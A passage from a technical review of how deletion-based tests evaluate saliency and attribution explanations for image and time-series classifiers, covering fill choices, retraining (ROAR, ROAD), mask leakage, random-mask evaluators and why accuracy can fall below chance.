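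With a separate correction for each level of blanking, MCal often left less bias than retraining did, but with a single correction for all levels it usually left more. MCal also raised accuracy at every level of blanking. Built-in support for missing values was less dependable. In the decision trees, it made the bias worse on two of the three data sets.

Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial fault in a model's outputs. Their results support this to the extent that a linear correction is enough to fix it. They don't show that the bias is just a constant shift towards one class, because the correction's matrix W can also mix the scores of different classes or reverse them. Fitting only the offset b would test whether a constant shift explains the bias.

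MCal could also serve as a control in a deletion test, because it learns from inputs with randomly chosen blanks. In the earlier five-vote classifier, four random deletions leave a vote that usually agrees with the majority, so MCal would not reverse the score, and accuracy after a signed deletion would remain 38.5%. In the earlier classifier with the constant input, blanking one of the two features at random gives either zero or the reversed label. MCal would therefore learn to reverse the score, and accuracy after deleting the constant would rise from 0% to 100%. If accuracy stays below chance after the correction, a general reaction to blanks is a less likely cause.

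### Masking every layer

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for a way to give convolutional networks something like a transformer's ability to drop tokens. Their method, layer masking, carries the mask through the network alongside the image:

1. Before each layer, it discards the values in the masked region.
2. It fills a thin border inside that region with averages of the neighbouring visible values, so that the filters don't react to a sharp edge.
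3. After the layer, it marks an output as visible if any of the inputs to it were visible.
4. Near the end, where the network averages over the whole image, it averages over the visible part only.

Most of layer masking's advantage over an ordinary grey fill depends on the border. Averaged over several kinds of region and orders of deletion, ResNet-50's accuracy was 56.0% with layer masking, 45.0% when zeros replaced the border, and 44.0% with the grey fill.

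The next table gives accuracy averaged over the whole course of deletion, for ResNet-50 and squares of 16 by 16 pixels.

| Method | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black fill | 18.1% | 34.0% | 58.2% |
| Grey fill | 24.0% | 37.4% | 62.1% |
| Layer masking | 57.7% | 48.4% | 70.3% |

With a black or grey fill, deleting random squares did more damage than deleting the most salient ones. A deletion test would therefore rank random scores above the saliency map. Balasubramanian and Feizi's explanation is that scattered squares look like a maze or crossword, whereas salient squares tend to form one solid patch. With layer masking, deleting the most salient squares did more damage than random deletion. When Balasubramanian and Feizi instead deleted irregular segments that follow the image's contours, random order did less damage than salient order with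 every method, which fits their explanation.

Layer masking can do worse than a grey fill. A ResNet-50 whose training had included grey patches averaged 72.3% with a grey fill in random order, against 60.5% with layer masking. The network had learned to treat grey as missing input, but its training had not included layer masking.

### Breaking the mask into four

Even if the fill colour is harmless, a mask that exactly covers a pair of sunglasses leaves a blank region shaped like sunglasses, which can reveal what was removed. Balasubramanian and Feizi separate three effects of masking an object: the loss of its content, the colour of the fill and the shape of the mask.

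To isolate the effect of shape, they cut the mask into four quarters of 112 by 112 pixels and move each to the diagonally opposite corner of the image. The blank area stays the same size and colour but no longer has the object's outline. They then compare accuracy under the rearranged and intact masks, using only photographs the network had classified correctly.

The broken mask uncovers parts of the object, so accuracy should be higher with it than with the intact mask under any method. The methods can therefore be compared by the size of this gap. If the outline helps the network identify the object, accuracy with the intact mask will be too high and the gap too small. Layer masking had the lowest average accuracy with intact masks and the highest with broken ones, which suggests that it depends least on the outline. For sunglasses and obelisks, the gap was much smaller with black or grey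 fills. Both objects have distinctive shapes, and their real colours are close to the fill.

For some birds, the fill instead caused errors. With a black fill, the network often classified a prairie grouse as a black grouse, and a bee eater as a kite or vulture. These errors depend on the label, as below-chance accuracy requires, but they may not be enough to produce it. In a balanced test of the two grouse, a network that labels every black silhouette "black grouse" still scores 50%. Accuracy would fall below chance only if the network also misclassified enough of the black grouse.

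Breaking the mask could also help in an ordinary deletion test. If accuracy is below chance with the explanation's mask but recovers with the broken one, the recovery may come from disrupting the outline or from uncovering evidence. Layer masking with the original mask would help to distinguish the two, because it removes the same content while weakening the cue from the outline.

### Black for one pixel, white for another

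The fill also determines whether replacing a pixel raises or lowers a class's score. In a linear model, changing a pixel from value x to fill r changes the score by w(r − x), where w is the pixel's weight. For a dark pixel with x = 0.3 and w = 1, a black fill (r = 0) lowers the score by 0.3, mid-grey (0.5) raises it by 0.2 and white (1) raises it by 0.7. The pixel is evidence for the class relative to black but against it relative to white, so a ranking that is correct for one fill can be wrong for another.

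Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023), in *A matter of attitude*, used the sign of the gradient to choose the fill. Brightening a pixel with a positive gradient would raise the class score, so they painted those pixels black. They painted pixels with a negative gradient white. They then measured how often the network's prediction stayed the same, averaged over the course of deletion. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the average was 0.11 with black on positive pixels and 0.12 with white on negative ones. Ordinary saliency maps, which don't use the sign, gave 0.23 and 0.22.

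An average of 0.11 is strikingly low for a curve that starts at 1. An answer unrelated to the original would match it about 10% of the time if the original answers were spread evenly over the classes. If the curve fell in a straight line to 10% and stayed there, it would have to reach 10% within about the first 3% of pixels. So either the answers changed almost at once or agreement fell below 10% for a while. This is relevant to the mechanism, but Llorente and colleagues measured agreement with the original answer, not accuracy, so they did not report below-chance accuracy.

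Researchers often choose a fill because it is neutral. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) uses the median colour of the training set to reduce the artefacts that zeros can cause. Filling each region with its own average colour changes the image even less, but *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that this hides less information from the network than using one colour for every region, especially when the regions are small and nearly uniform.

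### Eleven fills

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared eleven fills on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

- single colours: zero, a random colour, and the mean or median of the data set
- the average colour of the image itself
- noise from a uniform or a normal distribution
- pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small area
- images with part of their frequency information scrambled (either the strength of each frequency or its phase)

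In a comparison of more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, the order of the methods by deletion score changed so much from one fill to another that a researcher could favour a method by choosing the fill.

Picard and colleagues show that the best ranking can depend on the fill even in a linear model. When deleted pixels are set to zero, the best ranking orders pixels by value times weight, so input times gradient, integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion (deleting one feature at a time) all tie for best. If deletion instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel, the expected change in the score is half the pixel's weight, regardless of the pixel's value. Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient is then the best ranking. The direction in their proof looks wrong, since adding positive noise to a pixel with a positive weight raises the score, and the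 order that lowers the score fastest starts with the most negative weights. Their broader point still holds, because the best ranking depends on the fill either way.

Each fill was judged partly by how much information it removes, measured as the fall in the network's logits. It was also judged by how far it takes the image from the training data, measured as the distance between the altered image's internal representation in the network and that of the nearest training image. The fills that removed more information also moved images further from the training data. Most fills also failed a separate test in which the whole image consisted of fill, because the network still named a class with confidence.

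The paper's own fill is an image optimised for each network so that the activity just before the final layer is zero. The final layer still adds a constant to each class's score, so the network will favour the class with the largest constant. On a balanced test set, that would leave accuracy at chance.

They also argue against fills that depend on the image, such as patches painted in by a generative model. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and the test deletes the snow, the generative model may paint in more snow. The realistic fills that kept the second small classifier safe have this drawback because they keep the image close to real data partly by restoring what the test was meant to remove.

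### What the distance measure leaves open

About 80% of the deletion score arose at steps where the altered images were still close to the training data. For insertion, which starts from an image made entirely of fill, 80% of the score arose at steps where the images were far from the training data. This weakens the claim that deletion scores mostly reflect strange inputs, but it does much less to weaken the claim that below-chance accuracy is an artefact.

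Most of the area under a deletion curve lies at the start, where the curve is high. If the score for a class halves at every step, the first three steps contribute 87.5% of the total. Accuracy usually falls below chance late in the test, when the class score is low and adds little to the area. The images at those steps could be far from the training data, and a researcher should measure how far at the step where accuracy falls below chance.

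A small distance would not settle the matter either, because the nearest training image may belong to another class. A prairie grouse blacked out so that it looks like a black grouse could lie very close to the training images of black grouse, and the network would still be wrong because of the fill. The measure would miss this artefact because it detects unfamiliar images, not misleading ones.

### Separating the fill from the ranking

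Deletion scores reflect both the quality of a ranking and the damage from the fill. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) tried to separate the two in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. They found that the fill changed how six attribution methods ranked against each other, and they proposed a score called symmetric relevance gain. Like Samek and colleagues' measure, it is the area between the curves for the two orders of deletion. If a fill does the same general damage in both orders, subtracting one curve from the other cancels it.

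This works in the figures from Balasubramanian and Feizi. For square patches, accuracy in each salient order varies by 12 to 14 points across black, grey and layer masking, but the gap between the two orders is 24.2, 24.7 and 21.9 points respectively. For one set of irregular segments, the gaps are 64.3, 65.0 and 64.7 points.

But Picard and colleagues tried the same score with ten fills and twelve attribution methods, and the ranking of the methods still depended on the fill. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues had used only fills that remove little information. The cancellation also fails if one removal order produces scattered squares and the other a solid patch, since the network may react very differently to the two shapes. And the difference between the areas under the two curves can't show whether either curve went below chance.

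In *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, Wang and Wang (2024) compare deletion tests without relying on attribution methods. They object that researchers often judge a deletion test by whether it ranks familiar methods consistently, when the test is supposed to judge those methods. Their alternative, TRACE, searches directly for the deletion order with the best possible score. It starts with one order and tries swapping pairs of patches for 5,000 rounds. It keeps every swap that improves the score and occasionally one that worsens it, which helps it avoid settling on an order that no single swap can improve. On images cut into 16 patches, where they could calculate a limit on the best possible score, TRACE came very close to that limit.

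With these near-optimal orders, a ResNet-18 and 49 patches per image, the gap between the two directions of deletion was 31.7 for a zero fill, 32.5 for a mean fill and 33.8 for a blurred fill. Grad-CAM scored 16.2 to 17.4. The fill therefore made little difference with large patches, but it greatly changed the scores of pixel-level rankings. Under random deletion, smaller patches made the class probability fall faster for the same deleted area, and the difference between zero and blurred fills grew. ROAD, which fills a pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours, falls between a mean fill and a blur.

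Wang and Wang recommend large patches and prefer deleting the least relevant features first. They argue that deleting the most relevant first rewards a sudden fall in the score after a few small deletions, which a good test should avoid. Consistent with this, the orders that TRACE found for a most-relevant-first test looked like noise when patches were small and became meaningful when they were large. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) supports a similar view with satellite images. With a mean fill, its measure of a test's reliability was 0.75 for least relevant first and 0.64 for most relevant first. The most-relevant-first figure fell to 0.61 with a black fill and 0.58 with a random fill.

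This advice conflicts with the findings on distance. Wang and Wang prove that deleting the least relevant features first is equivalent to inserting the most relevant first, because both produce the same images in reverse order. In the insertion test, 80% of the score came from images far from the training data. Least relevant first may give more stable rankings partly because its score depends so heavily on the network's output for mostly blank images.

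It also does little to explain accuracy below chance, which tends to appear when supporting evidence is removed first, but one result from TRACE is relevant. When Wang and Wang deleted the least relevant patches first, the score for the predicted class often rose well above its starting value. Some patches had evidently been lowering that score, at least relative to the fill. If a test deletes the supporting patches and leaves these opposing ones in place, they can push the network towards another answer, as the opposing-evidence reading requires. Repeating the test with several fills would show whether the opposition comes from the patches themselves.

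## Retraining on deleted inputs, and masks that reveal the label

No fill can guarantee that a network will treat blank pixels as missing. An alternative is to train a new network on images that already contain the blanks, so that the blanks are familiar to it. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed the best-known version of this control, ROAR ("remove and retrain").

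### Training a new network on the deletions

ROAR has four steps:

1. Train a network on intact images and compute an attribution ranking for every image in both the training set and the test set.
2. In both sets, replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks on the altered training images, each from a fresh random start.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images, and compare it with the accuracy after deleting the same share of pixels at random.

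The argument for retraining is that a fall in accuracy without it is ambiguous. Accuracy may fall because the deleted pixels were informative or because the network had never seen such images. Hooker and colleagues showed how large the second effect can be with a ResNet-50 that had 76.68% accuracy on intact ImageNet images. After they deleted 90% of the pixels at random, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, while networks trained on such images reached 63.53%.

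Even an accuracy of 0.5% is above ImageNet's chance level of 0.1%, so the experiment is not a case of below-chance accuracy. It does show that blanks can ruin a network's performance without removing most of the label information.

The study covered 18 attribution methods on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes), with five networks for each combination of method, data set and share of inputs deleted. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy on ImageNet for some of the rankings. VarGrad, like squared SmoothGrad, combines gradients from noisy copies of the image, but takes their variance. Guided backprop is a gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network.

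| Ranking | 10% deleted | 50% deleted | 90% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65% | 69.13% | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 72.89% | 71.61% | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 72.94% | 70.97% | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.17% | 72.03% | 68.20% |
| Guided backprop | 72.29% | 71.18% | 70.38% |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 69.35% | 41.55% | 11.09% |
| VarGrad | 69.24% | 39.23% | 10.41% |

A method does better on this test when the retrained network is less accurate. Three popular methods did worse than random deletion when 50% and 90% of the inputs were deleted, while squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad did far better. None of the retrained networks came near chance. The lowest accuracy on any data set was 5.2%, on Birdsnap, which has 500 species and so a chance level of about 0.2%.

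### What a recovery shows

If a retrained network scores well above chance, the altered images still contain label information. A below-chance result already shows this, since reversing the answers of a two-class model that is right 20% of the time gives an accuracy of 80%. If retraining in that case gives much less than 80%, the problem is probably in the retraining, perhaps because the data set is too small.

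Accuracy that recovers after retraining doesn't show that the original model used the remaining information. In AttributionLab's two-image example, the network had learned to use the objects at the edge and ignore those in the centre. Deleting the edge objects lowers its accuracy to 50%. A new network trained on the altered images would learn to use the central objects and be right every time, so ROAR would give a perfectly correct explanation the worst possible score.

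Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the one that produced the attributions. They argue that if accuracy falls anyway, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If accuracy holds, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels carry the same information. They propose detecting this redundancy by looking for a sharp drop in accuracy once the last redundant features are removed. That works when the deletions eventually reach all the copies, but if the original network relied on only one copy, a correct ranking need not place the unused ones next.

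Their own artificial data show what retraining does well. Each input has 16 features,

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10,

where the label is the sign of z, η is noise shared by all the features, ε is separate noise for each feature, and a is zero except in the first four places. The other 12 features say nothing about z, but a linear model can use them to subtract η, so they are suppressors. Hooker and colleagues deleted these 12 first, the worst possible ranking by label information. The fixed model's accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. The retrained model's accuracy did not fall at all until the deletions reached the four informative features, because those four are enough to separate z from η.

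The fixed model's accuracy can't fall below 50% during those 12 deletions, because its output still contains z with the right sign, plus noise that is symmetric around zero. The deletions make its answers less reliable without reversing them, as did the fixed deletion of the suppressor in the earlier two-feature model.

*GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as indicating whether a method finds the key features of a data set more than it measures one particular model. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, similarly distinguish two ways of training a network to produce masks. A network trained against a fixed classifier finds the regions that matter to that classifier, while one trained against a pool of classifiers that keep learning from masked images looks for every region that any hypothetical classifier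 could use.

Masks for a fixed classifier and for a changing pool of classifiers can differ greatly. With one training objective, which rewarded masks for keeping the class recognisable inside the selected region and unrecognisable outside it, the selected region averaged 11.6% of the image for the fixed classifier and 52.1% for the pool. Its overlap with the boxes that people had drawn around objects scored 23.6 out of 100 for the fixed classifier and 64.7 for the pool. Phang and colleagues tried the pool because the small regions may be partly adversarial. But greater overlap with objects is not evidence that a mask describes the fixed classifier better, and they say that the pool may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier.

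### Solid blocks beat scattered pixels

Hooker and colleagues noticed that squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad appeared to remove whole objects, while the other methods spread their deletions more widely. Removing whole objects could be why these two methods did so well, whether or not they described the network better.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested the effect of mask shape with two rankings that ignore both the network and the image. One deletes pixels scattered at random, and the other deletes a single random rectangle of the same area. On CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, the accuracies after retraining were:

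| Share deleted | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A retrained network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the inside of a large rectangle. It is therefore easier for a method to beat scattered random deletion if its masks are compact than if they are spread out.

Song and colleagues then blurred the attribution maps. The blur doesn't use the network or the photograph, so by a theorem called the data processing inequality it can't add information about the network to the map. Blurring still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons (three data sets, nine kinds of map and three shares of pixels). In unblurred maps, mask smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in retrained accuracy between methods. A ROAR ranking is therefore weak evidence about which method describes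 a network best, unless the maps compared are about equally smooth.

### When the blank gives away the answer

Retraining has another fault, mask leakage, which is more directly relevant to below-chance accuracy. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a task in which a network must say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, which the test then deletes. A retrained network can still get the answer from the position of the hole, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR scores the good explanation as a bad one.

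Rong and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information. I(A; B) is the amount, in bits, by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and a vertical bar means "once we already know". Let C be the label, M the mask and x′ the altered image. The label information in the altered image then splits into three terms:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The first term is the information that the remaining pixels add to the mask, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is the mask information that can't be recovered from the altered image, and it offsets the second. If every deleted pixel is the same grey, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is close to zero and nearly all the mask's information counts towards the result. The total limits how accurate a retrained network can be but doesn't determine its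 exact accuracy.

In the left-or-right task, suppose each half of the image has 100 pixels. Background pixels have brightness 1, and the object covers 40 pixels of brightness 2. A fixed model adds up the brightness of each half and picks the half with the higher total. The object's half totals 140 and the other half 100, so the model is always right. An exact attribution ranks the object's pixels first.

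Setting those 40 pixels to zero lowers the total for the object's half to 60, while the other half still totals 100, so the model picks the wrong side every time. The explanation was correct, but the deleted pixels are now darker than the background and always on the correct side. Deleting 40 pixels at random would leave accuracy at almost 100%.

A network retrained on these images would learn to answer with the darker half and would always be right. In the formula, the remaining pixels add no information about the label beyond the mask, the mask carries one bit, and the mask is fully visible, so the sum is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. If the fill instead matches the background, the altered image is uniform and the mask is invisible. The sum is then 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and the fixed and retrained models are both right 50% of the time.

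The same leak therefore raises a retrained model's accuracy and can push a fixed model's accuracy below chance. The fixed model was never trained on blanked inputs, so it may treat a blank as evidence for the wrong class. Unlike the simple missingness bias in the last section, this misleading cue varies with the label.

Such cues are strong in real attribution masks. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 on the masks alone, with no pixel values. Using masks from the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% on full images and 10% by chance. This may be partly because the attribution method has access to the trained network, so the network's prediction can affect the mask's shape. The blanks in these images differ enough between classes that a fixed model could react to them differently depending on the label. The experiment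 is therefore relevant to the mechanism, but it isn't a below-chance result, because it doesn't show that a fixed model treats the blanks as evidence for the wrong class.

A direct test would be to put each mask on a plain background and compare the fixed model's prediction with the label of the image the mask came from. In the brightness example, accuracy on this test is 0%, which would show that the blank alone causes the error. If accuracy on plain backgrounds were at chance, the error would have to involve the pixels that remain.

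Leakage is worse when the experimenter uses the true label to choose the mask. For its ROAR test, *GANMEX* paired the classes and deleted from each image the features that distinguished its true class from the other class in the pair. The classifier retrained on that pair could then learn to recognise which class's ranking had produced the blanks, and so infer the label.

### A fill that hides the mask

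Rong and colleagues' remedy is to fill in the deleted pixels so that the mask is hard to see. They set each deleted pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share an edge with it and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Adjacent deleted pixels depend on each other, so the method solves for their values together. They add a little random noise so that a network can't detect the averaging. They call this noisy linear imputation. Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), uses it with the original model, without retraining.

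To check how well the new fill hid which pixels had been replaced, they trained a small network to identify the original pixels. It made almost no errors with a fixed fill and many more with the new one. Agreement between different versions of the deletion test also rose with the new fill. The table gives rank correlations between versions across eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10, where 1 means two versions rank the methods identically.

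| Versions compared | Fixed fill | Noisy linear fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, both retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, neither retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Retrained and not retrained, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retrained and not retrained, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Rong and colleagues conclude that retraining is no longer necessary. Skipping it also cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds with ROAR to 33 seconds with ROAD.

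ROAD has the advantage of testing the same model that the explanation is about. But the correlations are weak evidence about below-chance accuracy, since two versions of the test could rank eight methods identically while accuracy fell below chance in only one of them. The fill also restores some of the deleted information. Adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so a scattered mask deletes very little once the gaps are filled from their neighbours. The fill can also still depend on the mask's shape even when a detector can't find the mask. When Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps before running ROAD, the score improved in 78 of 81 comparisons.

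If accuracy is below chance with a black fill and returns to chance with this one, the visible blank probably caused the below-chance result. If accuracy rises well above chance, the result is harder to interpret, because the fill may have restored the evidence.

### Masks that work as a code

Some explanation methods train two networks together. A selector chooses which pixels to show, and a predictor predicts the class from those pixels. The predictor can be accurate even when the pixels show nothing useful, if the selector classifies the image itself and encodes the class in its choice of pixels.

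In *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery*, Zhmoginov, Fischer and Sandler (2019) deliberately produced masks that reveal the label. They added four solid rectangles to each image of a handwritten digit from 0 to 4 in the MNIST collection. The selector learned to encode the digit in the combination of rectangles it showed, often hiding the digit altogether, and the predictor was right about 99% of the time. When they opened extra random windows in the masks, which could only reveal more of the image, accuracy dropped to about 33% for some digits because the windows garbled the code.

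That is not below chance. With five digits, chance is 20%, and it applies to the whole test set, whereas the 33% is for the worst-affected digits. The extra windows were also unrelated to the digit, so there was no reason to expect them to turn one code word into another consistently. Swapping the masks for two digits, by contrast, would make a predictor that uses only the mask get both wrong.

Further training on masks with random windows raised the lowest accuracy for any digit to 70.3%. When Zhmoginov and colleagues used random windows from the start, the selector mostly showed parts of the digits themselves, and accuracy stayed above 93% with the windows in place.

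In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found a more extreme code in L2X, a published method of this kind. On all ten MNIST digits, its predictor was right 96.0% of the time when the selector showed it a single pixel. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a single pixel's position can carry up to 9.6 bits, more than the 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten digits.

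ROAR would not expose this, because a network retrained on the one-pixel images would learn the code too.

### Evaluators trained on random masks

Jethani and colleagues' alternative, EVAL-X, trains one evaluator on images from which each pixel has been deleted with probability one half, regardless of its content. These masks contain no label information, so the evaluator has to estimate the label from the values of the remaining pixels. The same evaluator can then test any number of explanation methods.

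| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

INVASE is another method that trains its selector and predictor together. REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues propose, trains its predictor on random masks instead.

The evaluator probably gave the same answer for all of L2X's images. In the standard MNIST test set, 11.35% of the digits are ones, so a model that always answered "1" would score 11.35%. A single pixel was also a very unusual input for the evaluator, because random masks keep about 392 of the 784 pixels and almost never fewer than 340. In theory a perfectly trained evaluator handles any subset, but this one had to extrapolate a long way. The conclusion about L2X still holds, since one pixel of a digit can't support 96% accuracy, but the same caution applies to any deletion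 test that removes far more than half the image.

An evaluator trained on random masks is more useful than ROAR for separating the causes of a below-chance result. In the five-vote classifier, any vote that remains after random deletion usually matches the label. The evaluator learns to follow the remaining votes, so after a signed deletion it is right only 38.5% of the time, like the original model. In the classifier with a constant input, the evaluator learns to copy x₁ and is always right. ROAR gives above-chance accuracy in both cases. If a random-mask evaluator also falls below chance, the selection of features is a more likely cause than the unfamiliarity of the blanks.

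The evaluator is still a different model from the one being explained. It estimates the dataset's label from the kept pixels, whether or not the original network would predict the same label from them. Jethani and colleagues note that the evaluator's training target can instead be the output of a trained model. An evaluator trained to reproduce the original network's outputs would match that network more closely, although it might rely on different pixels.

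Random masks also don't prevent one kind of leakage, which Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) describe in *Don't be fooled*. When an explanation is computed for the true class and the test keeps its top-ranked features, the explanation can leak the label just by hiding the evidence against it. In their example, a hospital note reads "pt denies chest pain", and the patient has a 55% chance of readmission. Without the word "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%.

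An evaluator trained on random masks treats the missing words as if they were removed at random, even when "denies" was left out on purpose. On heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge notes, many common attribution methods made the true label look more likely from a fraction of the input than from all of it. Some of this increase could be estimation error in the evaluator. The increase was much smaller for methods designed to match the whole distribution of class probabilities.

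This is the reverse of the deletion tests that ranked brain-scan voxels for the person's actual mental state. In the two-feature example from that discussion, deleting whichever random feature favoured the true class lowered accuracy to 25%. Keeping that feature and deleting the other would raise accuracy to 75%, even though both features are pure noise. Jethani and colleagues prove that using the predicted class instead prevents the leak on average. Explanations can still make individual predictions look more certain than they are.

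### F-Fidelity: a limit on how much to delete

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, keep more of the original model. They start from its trained weights and continue training on inputs with random deletions, up to a share β of the features. The test then deletes a random selection from the top s features rather than all of them, and never goes beyond the share that the model saw in training. If an input has N features, the share of the top s to be deleted is

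min(α, βN/s),

where α is a share that the experimenter chooses.

To check whether the test ranks explanations correctly, they took good explanations and replaced increasing proportions of them with noise, so the correct order was known in advance. The table gives the correlation between that order and the result of deleting top-ranked features, where −1 means a perfect ranking and +1 means an exactly reversed one.

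| Data and explanation | Plain deletion | ROAR | Limited random deletion, no fine-tuning | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, squared SmoothGrad | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

In three of the four rows, deleting fewer features at random was enough by itself, and the extra training made no difference. The extra training did help with Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, where ROAR had rated the noisiest maps best. Zheng and colleagues suspect leakage and perhaps poor convergence. Leakage would fit, because noise breaks up the outline that a retrained network could use to identify the class. The effect that Song and colleagues found should have done the opposite, because noise also scatters the deletions, and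 scattered deletions do less harm after retraining. Which effect is stronger evidently depends on the data and the method.

Plain deletion already ranked the explanations almost perfectly on two text tasks, and Zheng and colleagues recommend this simpler test for models that tolerate missing words.

The limit on deletion makes F-Fidelity poorly suited to studying below-chance accuracy. In the five-vote classifier, accuracy falls below 50% only after four deletions. If the test can delete only two of the five features, picked at random from the top four, accuracy is 86.5% and the effect never appears, even though the model and the explanation are the same. The fine-tuned model could still be useful without the limit. If its accuracy stays below chance after the full deletions, unfamiliarity with blanks is a less likely cause, though the inputs would again have more deletions than those it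 was trained on.

Fine-tuning also changes what the model relies on. Often removing the cue a network uses most during training can lead it to learn others, so the result may come from a more robust network than the one that produced the attributions.

### Below chance through cross-validation

A model retrained on plenty of data should not be reliably below chance. If the remaining features pointed to the wrong class, the model would have learned to associate them with the correct one. In small samples, cross-validation can produce below-chance accuracy even when the inputs contain no information about the label.

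Suppose a study has brain scans from ten patients and ten controls, and deletion has removed everything that distinguishes the two groups. A model trained on what remains predicts whichever label is more common in its training data. The researcher trains on 19 scans, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for every scan. When the test scan is a patient's, the training set has nine patients and ten controls, so the model predicts "control". The majority is reversed when the test scan is a control's, so the model predicts "patient" and is wrong on all 20 scans.

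A binomial test would put the probability of this at about one in a million. But the 20 results are not independent guesses, which is why *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)* warns against binomial tests for cross-validated accuracies. As with a leaky mask, the removal depended on the label. Taking the test scan out of the training set made the other class more common there. Real classifiers usually rely less on class frequencies, so the bias would be smaller but in the same direction.

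Leaving out one patient and one control together fixes the problem in the example. The training set stays balanced, and a model that gives both scans the same answer gets one of them right. A permutation test also works if the researcher repeats the whole cross-validation after each shuffle of the labels. Every shuffle still has ten of each label and so also gives 0%, which shows that the original result is unremarkable. Shuffling the labels against the recorded predictions, which is enough for a fixed model, would give about 50% on average and make the 0% look extraordinary. Repeating the cross-validation is slow, particularly in searchlight analyses, which train a separate classifier at each of many locations in the brain.

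In addition to this bias, accuracy varies by chance. With 20 scans, a model that guesses independently has a 5.8% probability of getting six or fewer right, so an accuracy of 30% from a retrained model would be weak evidence of anything, even with balanced training sets.

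## Time series classifiers: one class collapses and the other does not

A time series is a list of measurements in order, such as readings from an engine sensor. Researchers usually standardise the data to a mean of zero before training a classifier, so a zero fill replaces a reading with the average. However, *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* (2019) warned that a zero could itself indicate an anomaly. A network trained to detect engine faults may classify a run of zeros as a fault or as healthy operation. Deleting readings this way then changes its predictions for one class but not the other.

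### How the average comes to 50%

A hypothetical network correctly classifies 100 series from each of two classes and outputs "0" whenever its top-ranked readings are zero.

| True class | Answers before deletion | Answered "0" after | Answered "1" after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all "0" | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | all "1" | 100 | 0 | 0% |

As with the blanked images, the collapse brings overall accuracy to exactly 50%. A plot of that average would not show that every answer for class 1 had been reversed.

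Real networks make mistakes before deletion, and whether accuracy stops at chance depends on what happens to those mistakes. Suppose each class has 100 series and the network starts with 85 of each right. If deletion changes every "1" answer to "0", it also corrects the 15 mistakes in class 0, and accuracy is 50%. If those 15 series keep their wrong answer while all of class 1 changes to "0", accuracy is 42.5%. This is below chance because the network now answers "1" only for series from class 0. A researcher can check for this by tracking the series that the network misclassified at the start.

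The weighted F1 score can mislead in a different way. Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Time to Focus*, tested attribution methods with a zero fill on six data sets and plotted this score without separating the classes. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its series that the network finds with the share of the network's answers for that class that are right. In the table above, the F1 score after deletion is 0.67 for class 0 and zero for class 1, so the weighted average is 0.33. A reader who took 0.5 as the chance line would conclude that the network performs below chance, when it actually gives every series the same answer.

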